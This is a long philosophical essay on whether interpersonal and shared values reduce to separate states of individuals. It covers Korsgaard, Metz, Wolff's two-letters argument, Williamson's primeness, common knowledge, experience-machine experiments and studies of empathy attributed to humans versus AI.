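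Thomas Nagel argued that the first sort of reason implies the second. A man tormenting a stranger should imagine a stranger tormenting him. He would resent it as well as dislike it, and his resentment implies that his tormentor has a reason to stop. Since he is just another person to that tormentor, he must think that anyone's suffering gives others a reason to stop causing it.

Korsgaard thinks this conclusion can mean two things. Values might be part of the world, there for everyone to see, as Moore thought. Or one person's interests might become reasons for other people because of how they regard one another. She prefers the second account, which she calls intersubjectivism. It holds that values would not exist without people who can respond to reasons, and that everything good is good for somebody.

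She concludes that it is natural to deny that we can add values across people. If the mother's relief is worth 5 and her son's happiness 7, the 5 is good for her and the 7 is good for him, but the 12 is good for no one, and so it is not a value. McTaggart also held that every good belongs to an individual, but on his view the total would be 12. A person can therefore be an individualist about value and still reject the totals that utilitarianism requires.

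This makes it harder to say why numbers matter. Suppose a ferry captain can reach a rock with five stranded swimmers or another with one, but not both. Most people think she should save the five, but it is not obvious why if we can't add their lives together. Korsgaard could look for a policy that all six would accept before they knew who would be on which rock. Each has a five in six chance of rescue if captains always go to the larger group, and a one in six chance if they always go to the smaller one. Everyone therefore has reason to prefer the first policy, and that reason doesn't depend on the total being good for someone.

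Korsgaard thinks morality is something close to an agreement of this kind. She argues that philosophers who tried to escape utilitarianism usually kept its assumption that morality's purpose is to bring something about, and pictured one person doing something to or for another. She proposes starting from people doing something together, who have to find reasons they can share. The subject of morality, she writes, is "not what we should bring about, but how we should relate to one another". She thinks values arise from relations between people, so friendships, marriages and local communities may be sources of value alongside our common humanity.

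A hedonist gave the same total of 12 to the son who wrote loving letters and the son who paid a firm to write them. Korsgaard can explain what the second son did wrong without finding a lower total. He acts on a reason that he has to hide from his mother, so they cannot share it, and this is a fault in how he treats her even if she never feels any different. But her approach gives less guidance when two outcomes differ and nobody has treated anyone badly, as when a letter is lost in the post.

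Taylor also emphasised what people share, but he meant an understanding they already have, often because they grew up with it. For Korsgaard, people have to work out shared reasons with each other, and two strangers from different cultures can begin to do so. She also holds that everything good is good for someone, so a culture that was no longer good for anyone would have no claim on us.

### Metz on sharing a life and caring

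Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, has built a moral theory on ideas common in sub-Saharan Africa, including the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), he interpreted these ideas as placing the highest value on a certain kind of relationship. People in this relationship share a way of life, thinking of themselves as "we" and cooperating on common projects. They also care about one another, helping each other out of sympathy and for the other's sake.

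Neither caring about others nor sharing a way of life with them is enough by itself. A donor who sends money anonymously to a distant hospital cares about the patients but shares no life with them. The crew of a slave ship share a way of life, and may be loyal to one another, but they show the people in the hold the opposite of care. Friendships and good families have both, and Metz takes these as his model for how people should relate in general.

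In the 2007 essay, Metz described actions as right if they *promote* such relationships. This leaves the theory open to the familiar objection that it could justify a mayor in framing an unpopular man for murder, if that would restore harmony in a town brought close to civil war by the crime. In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), Metz instead bases right action on respect for people's capacity to share a life and care for one another. On this view, the mayor does wrong, however much harmony follows, because he treats a man who has that capacity as a mere tool. Metz has also drawn on African ideas about relationships to argue that artificial intelligence should not maximise utility.

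The change brings Metz closer to Korsgaard, since both now judge the mayor by how he treats the man he frames. But Korsgaard starts from people who have to justify themselves to one another, which a polite, distant neighbour may do well, while Metz asks for more warmth. His critics may reply that this is too much to ask. A hermit who paints beautifully and troubles nobody seems to be doing something worthwhile, and it is hard to explain why by pointing to his capacity for a shared life he has chosen to avoid.

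Metz's later theory also gives dignity to individuals, because each has the capacity to relate to others in this way, but not to languages or cultures in themselves. He could presumably accept the change in the valley as long as its people still lived together and looked after each other in the new language, while Taylor would at least mourn the old one.

Taylor and Metz would also judge some marriages differently. One couple agree that theirs is a great love and often say so, but neither helps when the other is ill. They have the common understanding that Taylor described but lack the care for each other that is half of what Metz values. Another couple have cooked, nursed and saved for each other for forty years, and neither has ever thought to ask what the marriage is worth. Taylor could say that they understand its value without putting it into words, as dancers share a rhythm, whereas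 Metz would not need them to have any view about its value.

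## Whether knowing another's happiness can be built from two separate states

Taylor, Korsgaard and Metz all start with people who are already dealing with one another. Wolff's argument needs only a mother who knows that her son is happy, so we can check it step by step. The fact that he is happy does not settle whether she knows it, but a better-chosen pair of facts, one about her mind and one about his, might settle it.

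### The two letters

The fact about her mind is plausibly that she is glad because she believes he is happy. So let $p$ now stand for "the mother is glad, believing that her son is happy", and let $q$ still stand for "the son is happy".

Suppose a mother's son is happy and writes to tell her so. She reads his letter, believes it and is glad. Suppose instead that a stranger who knows nothing about the son forges an identical letter. She believes it and is just as glad, and her son happens to be happy.

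| Which letter she reads | $p$ | $q$ | Does she know that he is happy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her son's | true | true | yes |
| The forger's | true | true | no |

A truth function of two statements gives one answer for each combination of true and false. With four combinations and two possible answers, there are $2^4 = 16$ such functions. Suppose one of them, $f$, correctly told us whether she knows. Her son's letter would require

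$$f(\text{true}, \text{true}) = \text{true},$$

and the forger's letter would require $f(\text{true}, \text{true}) = \text{false}$. No function gives two answers for the same inputs, so none of the sixteen can work.

The proof assumes that in the forged case she does not know her son is happy. Her belief is true, and she has good grounds for it because she recognises the handwriting. But the forger would have written the same words if her son had been miserable, so she is right only by luck. In the 1960s Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are justified but true only by luck, and most philosophers have since agreed that such people lack knowledge.

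The proof also depends on the wording of $p$. If $p$ had been "the mother *sees* that her son is happy", it would have been false in the forged case, and the proof would have failed. Williamson (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, calls an attitude factive if a person can have it only towards something true, and his examples include knowing, perceiving, remembering and regretting. A factive verb would put a fact about the son into a statement that is supposed to be about his mother alone.

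Gladness based on a belief avoids this problem. In Skidelsky's *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, Mary can be happy about the execution of the highwayman Dick Turpin even if he has escaped, because she only has to believe that he is dead. But she can't *enjoy* the execution if it never took place. Similarly, we learn only about the mother when she is happy about her son's happiness, but we learn about both of them when she enjoys an evening with him.

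A defender of separate states might say that $p$ and $q$ leave out too much. The son remembers writing a letter in the honest case but not in the forged one. If we replaced $q$ with "the son is happy and remembers writing to say so", the two cases would have different inputs.

We can answer this by changing the forged case. The son does write, but his letter slips behind a sorting machine, and by coincidence the forger's letter has exactly the same words. Mother and son now have the same experiences in both cases, at least until somebody finds the lost letter. Any statement about what either person's experience is like is therefore true in both cases or false in both, so no truth function of such statements can determine whether she knows. The coincidence is very unlikely, but it only has to be possible. The case also shows that her knowledge does not supervene on their states of consciousness,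 since it can differ when those states are the same.

Even $p$ may depend on more than the mother's consciousness. A woman with the same experiences who had raised a different boy would be thinking about a different son. Williamson argues that many ordinary beliefs depend on a person's surroundings in this way. For example, a traveller's belief is about tigers only if the animals she came across were tigers and not a lookalike species. If he is right, Wolff's opponents have even less to build the knowledge from. But the proof doesn't require him to be right, because the mother raised the same boy in both cases.

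### Adding the link between them

The obvious fix is to add a third statement, $r$, saying that the son's happiness caused his mother's belief. This statement is true when his letter arrives and false when the forger's does, so the truth-functional combination $p \land q \land r$ gives the right answer in both cases.

But $r$ is not about either person's state of consciousness. They have the same experiences whether the son's letter reaches his mother or gets stuck behind the machine, yet $r$ is true in one case and false in the other. Even in the forged case, it *seems* to the mother that her son wrote the letter, and it seems to him that his letter will reach her. Whether $r$ is true depends on events in a sorting office that neither of them saw.

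So in Wolff's terms, $p \land q \land r$ is a compound, but not a compound *private* value. A utilitarian can still give weight to $r$ as part of wide welfare.

The repair isn't quite complete. Suppose the son gives a noisy party because he is happy. A furious neighbour decides to trick the son's mother with a forged letter, and tosses a coin to choose whether to write that her son is happy or miserable. The coin toss selects "happy", and she believes the letter. The son's happiness has caused his mother's belief, but she still doesn't know that he is happy. We would have to say that his happiness must cause her belief *in the right way*, and then explain what the right way is.

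Williamson doubts that anyone can say what must be added to true belief to make it knowledge without using the idea of knowledge. A third condition is easy to find if it can be circular. We could say that a mother knows her son is happy if she believes it, it is true, and she is such that if she truly believes it, she knows it. But the last condition uses the word we were trying to define. Williamson compares this to colour. Everything red is coloured, but we can't say what else a coloured thing needs in order to be red without mentioning red.

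Philosophers have proposed many definitions that work in most cases, but Williamson uses another comparison to argue that refining them may never produce a correct one. We could almost define a parent as an ancestor who is not also an ancestor of an ancestor. This fails only in rare cases, such as when a man has a son by his own daughter and is therefore both the boy's father and his grandfather. But no refinement that mentions only ancestry will fix the definition.

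For Wolff's purposes, it doesn't matter who is right about this, because the link between mother and son is not part of what either of them experiences, whether or not we can define it.

### Williamson's argument that knowing is prime

In a more general argument, Williamson lets his opponents use facts about the post as well as facts about people's minds. He calls a condition *narrow* if it depends only on what is going on inside a person, and *environmental* if it depends only on what is going on outside. A *composite* condition is one narrow condition plus one environmental condition. A condition that we can't divide this way is *prime*.

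To show that a condition is prime, we need two cases where it holds and a third where it doesn't. The third must match the first on the inside and the second on the outside. He gives the example of a property that a black ball and a white cube both have but a black cube lacks. That property can't be just a colour plus a shape.

His example of knowledge is about a rigged election. Smith and Brown both correctly tell a listener that somebody rigged it. In each case the listener trusts one of them, and only one of them is trustworthy.

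| Case | Whom the listener trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does the listener know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Smith | Smith | yes |
| β | Brown | Brown | yes |
| γ | Smith | Brown | no |

Suppose that knowing were a narrow condition $D$ plus an environmental condition $E$. The listener knows in α, so $D$ holds there, and it must also hold in γ because the listener's internal state is the same in both cases. The listener also knows in β, so $E$ holds there, and it must also hold in γ because the surroundings are the same in both cases. The listener would then know in γ. But the listener does not know in γ, because there the listener believes an unreliable man who happens to be right, so knowing is prime.

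Smith and Brown could just as well be the son's flatmates, who both write to tell his mother that he is happy. Her son's mind is part of her environment, and so are his flatmates' honesty and the post. In γ, she trusts someone who wrote to her, and someone trustworthy wrote to her, but they are different people. To rule this out, we have to mention what is inside and outside her *together*, by saying that she trusts the person who is in fact trustworthy.

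The argument assumes that we can combine any inner state with any surroundings. Williamson admits this is not always possible, since the laws of nature may rule out some combinations. But he thinks any such limit would be a bigger problem for his opponents, because they want to separate inner states from surroundings.

In *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, Ruben objects that Williamson confuses general conditions with specific ones. If the condition is knowing *from Smith*, then α and β are examples of two different conditions. If it is knowing from *someone*, then its parts should not mention Smith or Brown either, and there is nothing to recombine. The objection doesn't seem to defeat the argument, because $D$ and $E$ can be as general as we like. Ruben doesn't object to a definition on which the listener trusts someone who is trustworthy. But this definition requires the trusted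 person and the trustworthy person to be the same, so it is not a narrow condition plus an environmental one.

Ruben also reports an objection by Adam Leite that is more troubling for anyone using Williamson's result to support Wolff. Driving on the right is lawful where the law requires it, and so is driving on the left where the law requires that. But driving on the right is unlawful where the law requires driving on the left. Lawful driving is therefore prime by Williamson's test, yet it seems to consist only of how someone drives, what the law requires, and whether the two match.

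One of Wolff's own examples supports Leite. A relative who thinks it unfair for either mother or son to be happy without the other wants them to be both happy or both unhappy. This condition is prime, because it fails if we combine the mother from a case where both are happy with the son from a case where both are unhappy. But it is also a truth function of two separate states, which Wolff would call a compound private value, so being prime doesn't make something an interpersonal value.

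Williamson points out that "and" is only one truth function, and that conditions joined by "or" can also be prime. He doesn't think prime conditions are mysterious or belong only to minds, and one of his examples is a ship's being anchored to the seabed. He claims to rule out only definitions that use "and", but he lets his opponents include any facts about the surroundings. The two letters rule out all truth functions, but only when their parts are states of consciousness.

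*Primeness, Internalism, Explanation* (2009) defends the view that knowing and remembering are composite rather than prime, and that they have distinctive roles in explaining what people do. The environment clearly contributes to knowing, since nobody can know that all swans are white when some are black. But to show that knowing is composite in Williamson's sense, a critic would have to separate the environment's contribution from the knower's in the case of Smith and Brown.

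Williamson thinks we need the idea of knowledge to explain behaviour. A burglar spends all night searching a house and risks getting caught. His persistence makes sense if we say he knew there was a diamond in the house. If he only had a true belief, it might have come from a false tip that the diamond was under the bed, in which case he would probably have left after looking there.

The mother's gladness is fragile in the same way when the letter is a forgery. If the police catch the forger and tell her, she no longer has any reason to think that her son is happy, although he still is. A hedonist can therefore value her knowledge because it protects her gladness, but only where the forgery might be discovered.

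Williamson also holds that knowing is a state of mind, although it depends partly on the outside world, and this is awkward for Wolff. On this view, reading the son's letter and reading the forger's put the mother in different states of *mind*, even though the two experiences are exactly alike to her. Her knowledge would then count as a simple private value if we defined such a value as a state of one person's mind. Wolff's conclusion holds only because private values consist in states of *consciousness*.

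### Knowing that the other knows

For a social value, the son must also be aware that his mother is aware. Philosophers and economists study this as common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, which requires only that each person knows the fact. For mother and son, the first three levels of common knowledge are as follows.

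| Level | The mother's knowledge | The son's knowledge | How the level can be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $K_m q$ | $K_s q$ | The mother has heard nothing |
| 2 | $K_m K_s q$ | $K_s K_m q$ | A neighbour has told her, but the son doesn't know that |
| 3 | $K_m K_s K_m q$ | $K_s K_m K_s q$ | The neighbour has told him that she knows, but she is unaware of this |

The higher levels can change what people do. In one of the encyclopedia's puzzles, diners at a barbecue can see the sauce on other people's faces but not on their own. Suppose there are two diners, both messy. Each can already see that at least one of them is messy. The cook now says so aloud, so each also knows that the other knows it. The cook then promises to keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other would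 have seen that and realised that the cook meant him. He did nothing, so my face must be dirty too." At the second ring, both reach for a napkin.

No one could think through an endless series of such thoughts. David Lewis, an American philosopher who analysed common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), avoided this problem by starting from something public, such as an announcement or a telephone call. He set three conditions, which for the call are: everyone has reason to believe that the call is taking place; the call gives everyone reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe this; and the call gives everyone reason to believe that the son is happy.

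The mother concludes from the call that her son is happy and that he can tell she has heard him. If they also know that they reason alike, she can expect him to reach the same conclusions, and to expect the same of her, and so on without end. Neither has to think any of this through, because Lewis required only endless *reasons* to believe, which people can have without using them, much as someone who can add has reason to believe countless sums she will never work out.

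Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge" because what people believe in this way may not be knowledge, or even true. Suppose a doctor who has read the wrong file tells the mother and son together that the son is cured. The conversation can meet all three of Lewis's conditions even though the son is still ill. The mother wants her telephone call to create common knowledge in the stricter sense, so the news must be true and they must both know it.

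In *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention* (2007), Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher who writes about social groups, gives an ordinary example of common knowledge. Two women briefly find themselves walking side by side along a pavement, neither speaking nor gesturing, and soon one draws ahead. While they are together, both realise that they are close to each other and that this is "entirely out in the open" between them. Each has enough evidence to be sure that the other is there and that the other has the same evidence, and so on. Gilbert supposes only that each woman senses this openness, not that she works through these steps.

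The women have reciprocal awareness, but perhaps neither cares about it. If so, their awareness is not a social value in Wolff's sense, because nobody takes an interest in it.

Gilbert thinks something changes when people acknowledge each other. She recalls sitting in a library when a man sat down opposite her. She looked at him until he looked up, they nodded and smiled, and both went back to what they were doing. In her view, they had now committed themselves *jointly* to recognising that they were there together. A joint commitment arises when each person expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge. Each then owes it to the other to act accordingly. Gilbert uses this to explain what Taylor thought had changed for the passengers on the train when one of them remarked on the heat.

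She agrees with Taylor that "we recognise this" doesn't mean "I recognise it and you recognise it". But she adds that the extra element is only the two people in a particular relationship, not something that exists apart from them, so her account is compatible with Wolff's denial that collective minds exist. It is less clear that two strangers owe each other anything after a nod. If the man had later pretended not to recognise her, many people would call him rude without thinking he had broken a commitment.

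Whether reciprocal awareness is harder to reduce than simple knowledge depends partly on this dispute. Without joint commitment, the common knowledge of mother and son is just a very long "and":

$$K_m q \land K_s q \land K_m K_s q \land K_s K_m q \land K_m K_s K_m q \land \dots$$

Each part describes what one person knows. If we accept such statements as building blocks, common knowledge is an infinite truth-functional combination of them. The $K$ in each part is the obstacle to reducing common knowledge to states of consciousness, as it was with the astronomer's comet, so the son's awareness adds no new logical difficulty.

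If we required only true beliefs, even that obstacle would disappear. "The mother believes that he is happy, and he is" is a truth function of a belief and a fact, and we can build further levels the same way. The sociologist Erving Goffman described people in each other's company as sharing a focus of attention, perceiving that they share it, and perceiving that they perceive this. Scheff's *Awareness Structures* turns these levels into a measure of how close two people are. They might agree or disagree about a political slogan, for example, and each can be wrong about whether the other agrees and about whether the other realises what they themselves think. Two people who make none of these four possible errors have solidarity, and two who make all four are completely alienated.

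By this measure, a mother and son could have perfect solidarity if one forger told her that he is happy, another told him that she has heard, and everything each believed about the other happened to be true. This matters little for Scheff, who wants a definition that researchers can use, because people rarely get so much right by luck. But it shows why Wolff needs awareness to mean knowledge. If it meant only true beliefs about each other, he could not use the two letters to show that interpersonal and social values are more than compounds of separate facts about each person.

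### From what she knows to what is good

The two letters refute the claim that everything people want is a state of one person's consciousness or a truth-functional combination of such states. Many mothers want to know how their sons are, and no such combination amounts to knowing. If Bentham thought that people are moved only by pleasure and pain, he was wrong about these mothers. The letters don't refute Sidgwick, who accepted that people want knowledge and denied only that it is good in itself.

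Bentham's view that a community consists only of its members also survives. The mother's knowledge is not a truth function of the two states, but it may still supervene on all the facts about the people involved and how they are connected. The two cases differ in who wrote the letters that reached her. If we copied everything about mother, son, forger and sorting office, it is hard to see how she could know in the original but not in the copy. Williamson allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a complete description of what is inside and outside a person settles what that person knows. He objects only that such a description would often explain the person's behaviour poorly, because it would include too much that made no difference.

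Someone who believes that only individuals exist can therefore accept every result so far, and so can Taylor. But none of these results supports his claim that a culture is good in itself. The forged letter supports only his claim that some kinds of shared awareness can't be broken down into separate states of consciousness.

Neither result is enough to establish a conclusion about value. Suppose the mother sneezes because her son has sneezed. As we saw with Kennedy and Chernobyl, "because" is not truth-functional, so this fact is not a truth function of the two sneezes. But nobody thinks it is valuable. The happiness of both mother and son, however, is plainly good, and it is a simple truth function of their separate states. Supervenience also leaves open which facts matter to value. Sidgwick and Moore could agree that the value of what happens to mother and son supervenes on all the facts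 about them, even though Sidgwick held that only the facts about their happiness matter.

The wide accounts of welfare remain viable because they can count the link between mother and son. Their defenders still have to explain how much that link is worth, and to whom. Hurka can still doubt that a true belief adds any value to the mother's pleasure, Moore can give extra value to the whole, and Korsgaard can object to the forger's deceit without comparing totals.

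Williamson's claim that knowing is a state of mind would matter more to Kagan and McTaggart. Kagan held that a benefit must make a difference in the person, so he could then say that the mother who has her son's letter is better off than the mother who has the forger's, because their minds would differ. He might reply that he meant only what is going on inside her, and then the two mothers would still be equally well off. McTaggart could say that knowledge is a better state than lucky belief, and that its value belongs entirely to the mother who has it.

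As with the letters from the firm, a hedonist has to treat the two letters as equally good for the mother and equally good for her son. If nobody else is better or worse off, it follows from Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for every individual, that the outcomes are equally good overall. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that the mother lost something worth having when her son's letter slipped behind the machine.

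## Whether real contact is worth more than its exact appearance

The mother lost little, if anything, when her son's letter slipped behind the machine, so it is hard to be confident about her case. Philosophers usually ask the same question about someone who is wrong for a whole lifetime about the things that matter most to them.

### The machine and the deceived businessman

Robert Nozick described an experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and scientists stimulate it so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses her experiences in advance, then forgets choosing them. In this version she comes out every two years, but in *The Examined Life* (1989) Nozick asked readers whether they would go in for the rest of their lives, assuming that nobody outside would need their help because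 everyone else could use a machine too. He expected most people to refuse.

In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out the argument that philosophers build on this refusal. Most reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their duties to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. To reach a conclusion about welfare, we must also assume that it matters to them because it is good for them. For decades most philosophers found this convincing. The New Statesman (2025) quotes Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, as saying that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish".

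But the machine takes away too much at once to show whether contact with other people matters. Its user has no real friends, but she also doesn't really climb mountains or write novels. Much also depends on who else is inside. *Contact with reality*, an essay on such cases, notes that other living people might share the simulated world, and that simulated people might be conscious if they were sophisticated enough. We can separate the surroundings from the people as follows.

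| Life | Are the surroundings real? | Do the other people really care? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life among friends | yes | yes |
| A machine shared with those friends | no | yes |
| Ordinary life among people who only pretend | yes | no |
| A machine with nobody else in it | no | no |

Someone who would happily enter the shared machine but not the solitary one cares more about the people than about the surroundings.

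The third life is that of a businessman imagined by Shelly Kagan. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. He never finds out, and his life feels exactly as it would if they were sincere. His dinners and business deals are real, and he talks every day to conscious people who know him well. He lacks almost nothing except the love and respect he thinks they feel. His story involves no tank to fear and no decision to enter one, so a reader who pities him can't be reacting to the technology.

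The mother's belief was true whichever letter she read, and only the link between her and her son was missing. The businessman's belief is false, so his case tests whether it matters that other people really care about us, not whether knowing that they do is better than being right by luck.

Readers may also be reacting to the family's greed. To rule that out, suppose that his wife stopped loving him years ago and pretends out of kindness, though pretending makes her own life somewhat worse. Korsgaard could still object that she acts on a reason she has to hide from him. But many people would think he was missing something even if they admired her for pretending.

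### What the businessman lacks

Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, argues that philosophers have overlooked an ambiguity in such examples. The businessman's life may be worse because his family doesn't love him, or because he is so wrong about them. We can separate these explanations by comparing four men who all want their families to love them.

| The man's situation | Only feelings count | Only the facts count | Only knowledge counts | The facts count, but only if he knows them |
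|---|---|---|---|---|
| They love him, and he knows it | benefit | benefit | benefit | benefit |
| They don't love him, and he knows it | harm | harm | benefit | harm |
| They don't love him, but he thinks they do | benefit | harm | no benefit | neither |
| They love him, but he thinks they don't | harm | benefit | no benefit | neither |

It is hard to believe that the man in the last row, who spends his life feeling unloved, is as well off as the man in the first, yet he would be if only the facts counted. If only knowledge counted, a man would benefit as much from learning that his wife despises him as from learning that she adores him.

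On the view in the last column, love can benefit a person only if he knows about it. This explains why the businessman is worse off than a man whose family is sincere. But it also implies that his family's contempt does him no harm until somebody tells him, which gives his friends a reason to keep quiet. Hawkins suggests combining this view with the idea that knowledge is good in itself, so that learning the truth would be both good and bad for him. She is undecided about the view itself, but she finds it plausible that knowing the important facts of one's own life is good in itself. She thinks her life would be worse if she developed dementia and forgot her children, even if she felt no regret.

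Hawkins thinks a person should know roughly how the most important people in his life feel about him, and the businessman doesn't. She doesn't think people need to know everything, though. A man who is fairly funny and believes he is very funny may be no worse off for it. She also allows that some truths are too painful to be good for anyone. In an example she takes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman called Asta wants to know how her son died in a war, and a soldier tells her that he suffered terribly. Hawkins thinks that if this knowledge destroys Asta, it was not good for her, even though she wanted it.

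Hawkins then doubts that knowledge is any better for a person than true belief, a suggestion that matters a great deal for Wolff. She imagines Julia, who believes that her husband Charles loves her and that they have enjoyed travelling the world together. These beliefs are true, but by some extraordinary fluke they have no reliable connection with the facts. Hawkins can't see how a better connection would have made Julia's life better for her.

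If she is right, the mother is as well off with the forger's letter as with her son's. A true belief, unlike knowledge, is a truth function of a belief and a fact. So if Charles's love is a state of his consciousness, what benefits Julia is close to what Wolff called a compound private value. The knowledge that Wolff showed to be irreducible would then add nothing to anyone's welfare. This would not help hedonists, though, because the businessman's belief that his wife loves him is false, so he lacks the compound too.

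Some readers will think Julia's marriage would be better if she believed in Charles's love *because* he loved her. Hawkins admits she has struggled with this point herself.

### Experiments with the machine

De Brigard (2010) ran the first well-known experiment on Nozick's argument in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asking people about leaving an experience machine instead of entering one. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that you have by mistake spent your whole life in such a machine, and asks whether you would like to leave.

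De Brigard gave this story to groups of 24 students. He told one group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third nothing about their real lives. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87 per cent preferred the machine to prison, and 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of 13 per cent choosing reality fits only the prison version.

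De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. He therefore thought their refusal of Nozick's offer should not be taken as evidence that they value contact with reality. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returned to the argument and added that people may also be avoiding risk.

With only 24 people in a group, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with anything from about 30 to 70 per cent among students in general. The story is also a problem, because anyone who leaves the machine loses every friend she thinks she has and has to start again among strangers. Her wish to stay may show how much she cares about particular people.

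Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to write a fairer version of Nozick's story. In it, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of the two permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris himself, and about 55 per cent chose the machine. He gave Nozick's original story to 79 others, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in.

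Weijers also tested versions in between, and gave the size of each step in his later slides.

| Change to the story | Rise in the share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing distracting details from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Making the stranger's past half machine and half reality | 12 points |

Only the last change targeted status quo bias alone, and it accounts for less than a third of the total. Choosing for a stranger may reduce the same bias, but it also removes any distress people feel at the thought of entering a tank themselves. Weijers concluded that his story provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to welfare.

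Rowland pointed out that the machine also offered Boris much more pleasure. Someone who values both pleasure and reality will choose the machine if the extra pleasure outweighs whatever reality is worth apart from pleasure, so Weijers's result does not show that reality has no such worth. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and told participants that the machine was safe and would never break down. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 said that they had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

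The two results are consistent if many people think that $0 < R < D$, meaning that reality is worth something, but less than a great deal of extra pleasure.

Critics of Rowland's study object first that people could not give the hedonist's answer, that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replied that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the two answers. The second objection is harder to answer. Boris loses nothing by living in reality in this story, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, just in case. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. Rowland's result therefore shows that hardly anyone is certain that reality is worthless, but not how much people value it.

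None of these stories separates real people from real surroundings. Weijers (2018) came closer in *Experience Machine Experiments*. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine where they would meet convincing copies of the people they loved, and 42 per cent thought it best for themselves to accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again, and 68 per cent of this group thought it best to accept. Weijers estimated that losing existing relationships makes reality only about half as valuable.

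The 26-point change suggests that people stay in reality largely for the sake of other people, but a hedonist can explain the change too. In the second story, anyone who stays outside will be lonely, and anyone who goes in will feel surrounded by friends. To learn whether people want real company or only the feeling of company, researchers would have to keep the feelings the same, as Rowland did, and change only whether the friends were real.

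After controlling for answers to his other questions, Weijers also found that people who described their relationships as supportive were, if anything, more willing to enter the machine. This is odd if people refuse the machine for the sake of such relationships. But he had tested many possible predictors and warned that he had not yet corrected for this, so the result may be a coincidence.

### Whether a contented person is happy

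*The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, by Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, tested whether people would call someone happy if she felt content but lived badly. Participants read about Maria, who enjoys her days and wouldn't want to be doing anything else. Some read that she was caring, with a loving family and close friends. Others read that she was shallow, had no real friends and lived for parties and social status. Those who read the first description agreed significantly more strongly that Maria was happy.

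The researchers also described a version of Maria who felt terrible all the time and regarded her life as a failure. Whether she had real friends made no significant difference to how willing participants were to call her unhappy. Participants seem to have judged unhappiness by how a person feels, while also considering how she lives when judging happiness.

The shallow Maria presumably knows what her life is like, whereas the businessman doesn't. In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips, Nyholm and Liao report a later experiment that comes closer to his situation. Sarah is a cheerful nurse at a children's hospital who is highly satisfied with her life. In some versions she gives the children medicine to help them, and in others she gives them pesticide to poison them. Ten years after her death, scientists discover that what she gave the children had made some of them better or, in other versions,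 worse. The effect could therefore be the opposite of what she intended.

The researchers recruited 91 people online and excluded 10 who misunderstood how Sarah felt. On average, the rest rated her happiness 6.67 out of 7 when she meant to help the children and 5.38 when she meant to poison them. (The chapter also prints the lower figure as 5.83, which doesn't fit its other averages.) What she actually did to the children made no significant difference to the ratings.

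Another group rated how good Sarah's life had actually been. When she meant to help, the average rating was 6.00 if the medicine worked and 4.57 if it did harm. So people thought a fact Sarah never learned could make her life worse, though not that it could make her less happy.

If people think the same way about love, they will say that the businessman was happy but did not have a good life, which is roughly what a defender of wide welfare would say. But participants may have meant that Sarah's life was less *admirable* when her medicine hurt children, rather than worse for her. In that case their judgment may not carry over to the businessman, since nobody would think him less admirable because his wife was pretending.

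A hedonist need not worry much about the word "happy". He can agree that ordinary speakers hesitate to call a cheerful poisoner happy, and still hold that her pleasure was good for her while it lasted.

### The same sympathy from a person or a machine

People now receive sympathetic messages from computer programs, so researchers can test part of the question without a thought experiment. In "Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy" (2025), Rubin and colleagues reported nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People described something that had upset or moved them and received a reply written by a language model. The researchers told some that a person had written it, and others that an AI had.

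People who believed that a person had written to them found the reply more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed care or shared feeling rather than understanding. This makes sense, because a program can describe someone's problem accurately without feeling anything, but "I feel for you" is false if nobody does. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) gives a practical reason for such comparisons, which is that relationships with AI can replace relationships with people.

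A hedonist can count all of this difference in feeling as a benefit, as when a grieving man feels better because he thinks a person wrote to him. But in these comparisons, no person had written to anybody. Like the businessman, the people who felt better were comforted by sympathy that nobody felt. The studies show that *believing* in another mind is pleasant, even when the belief is false.

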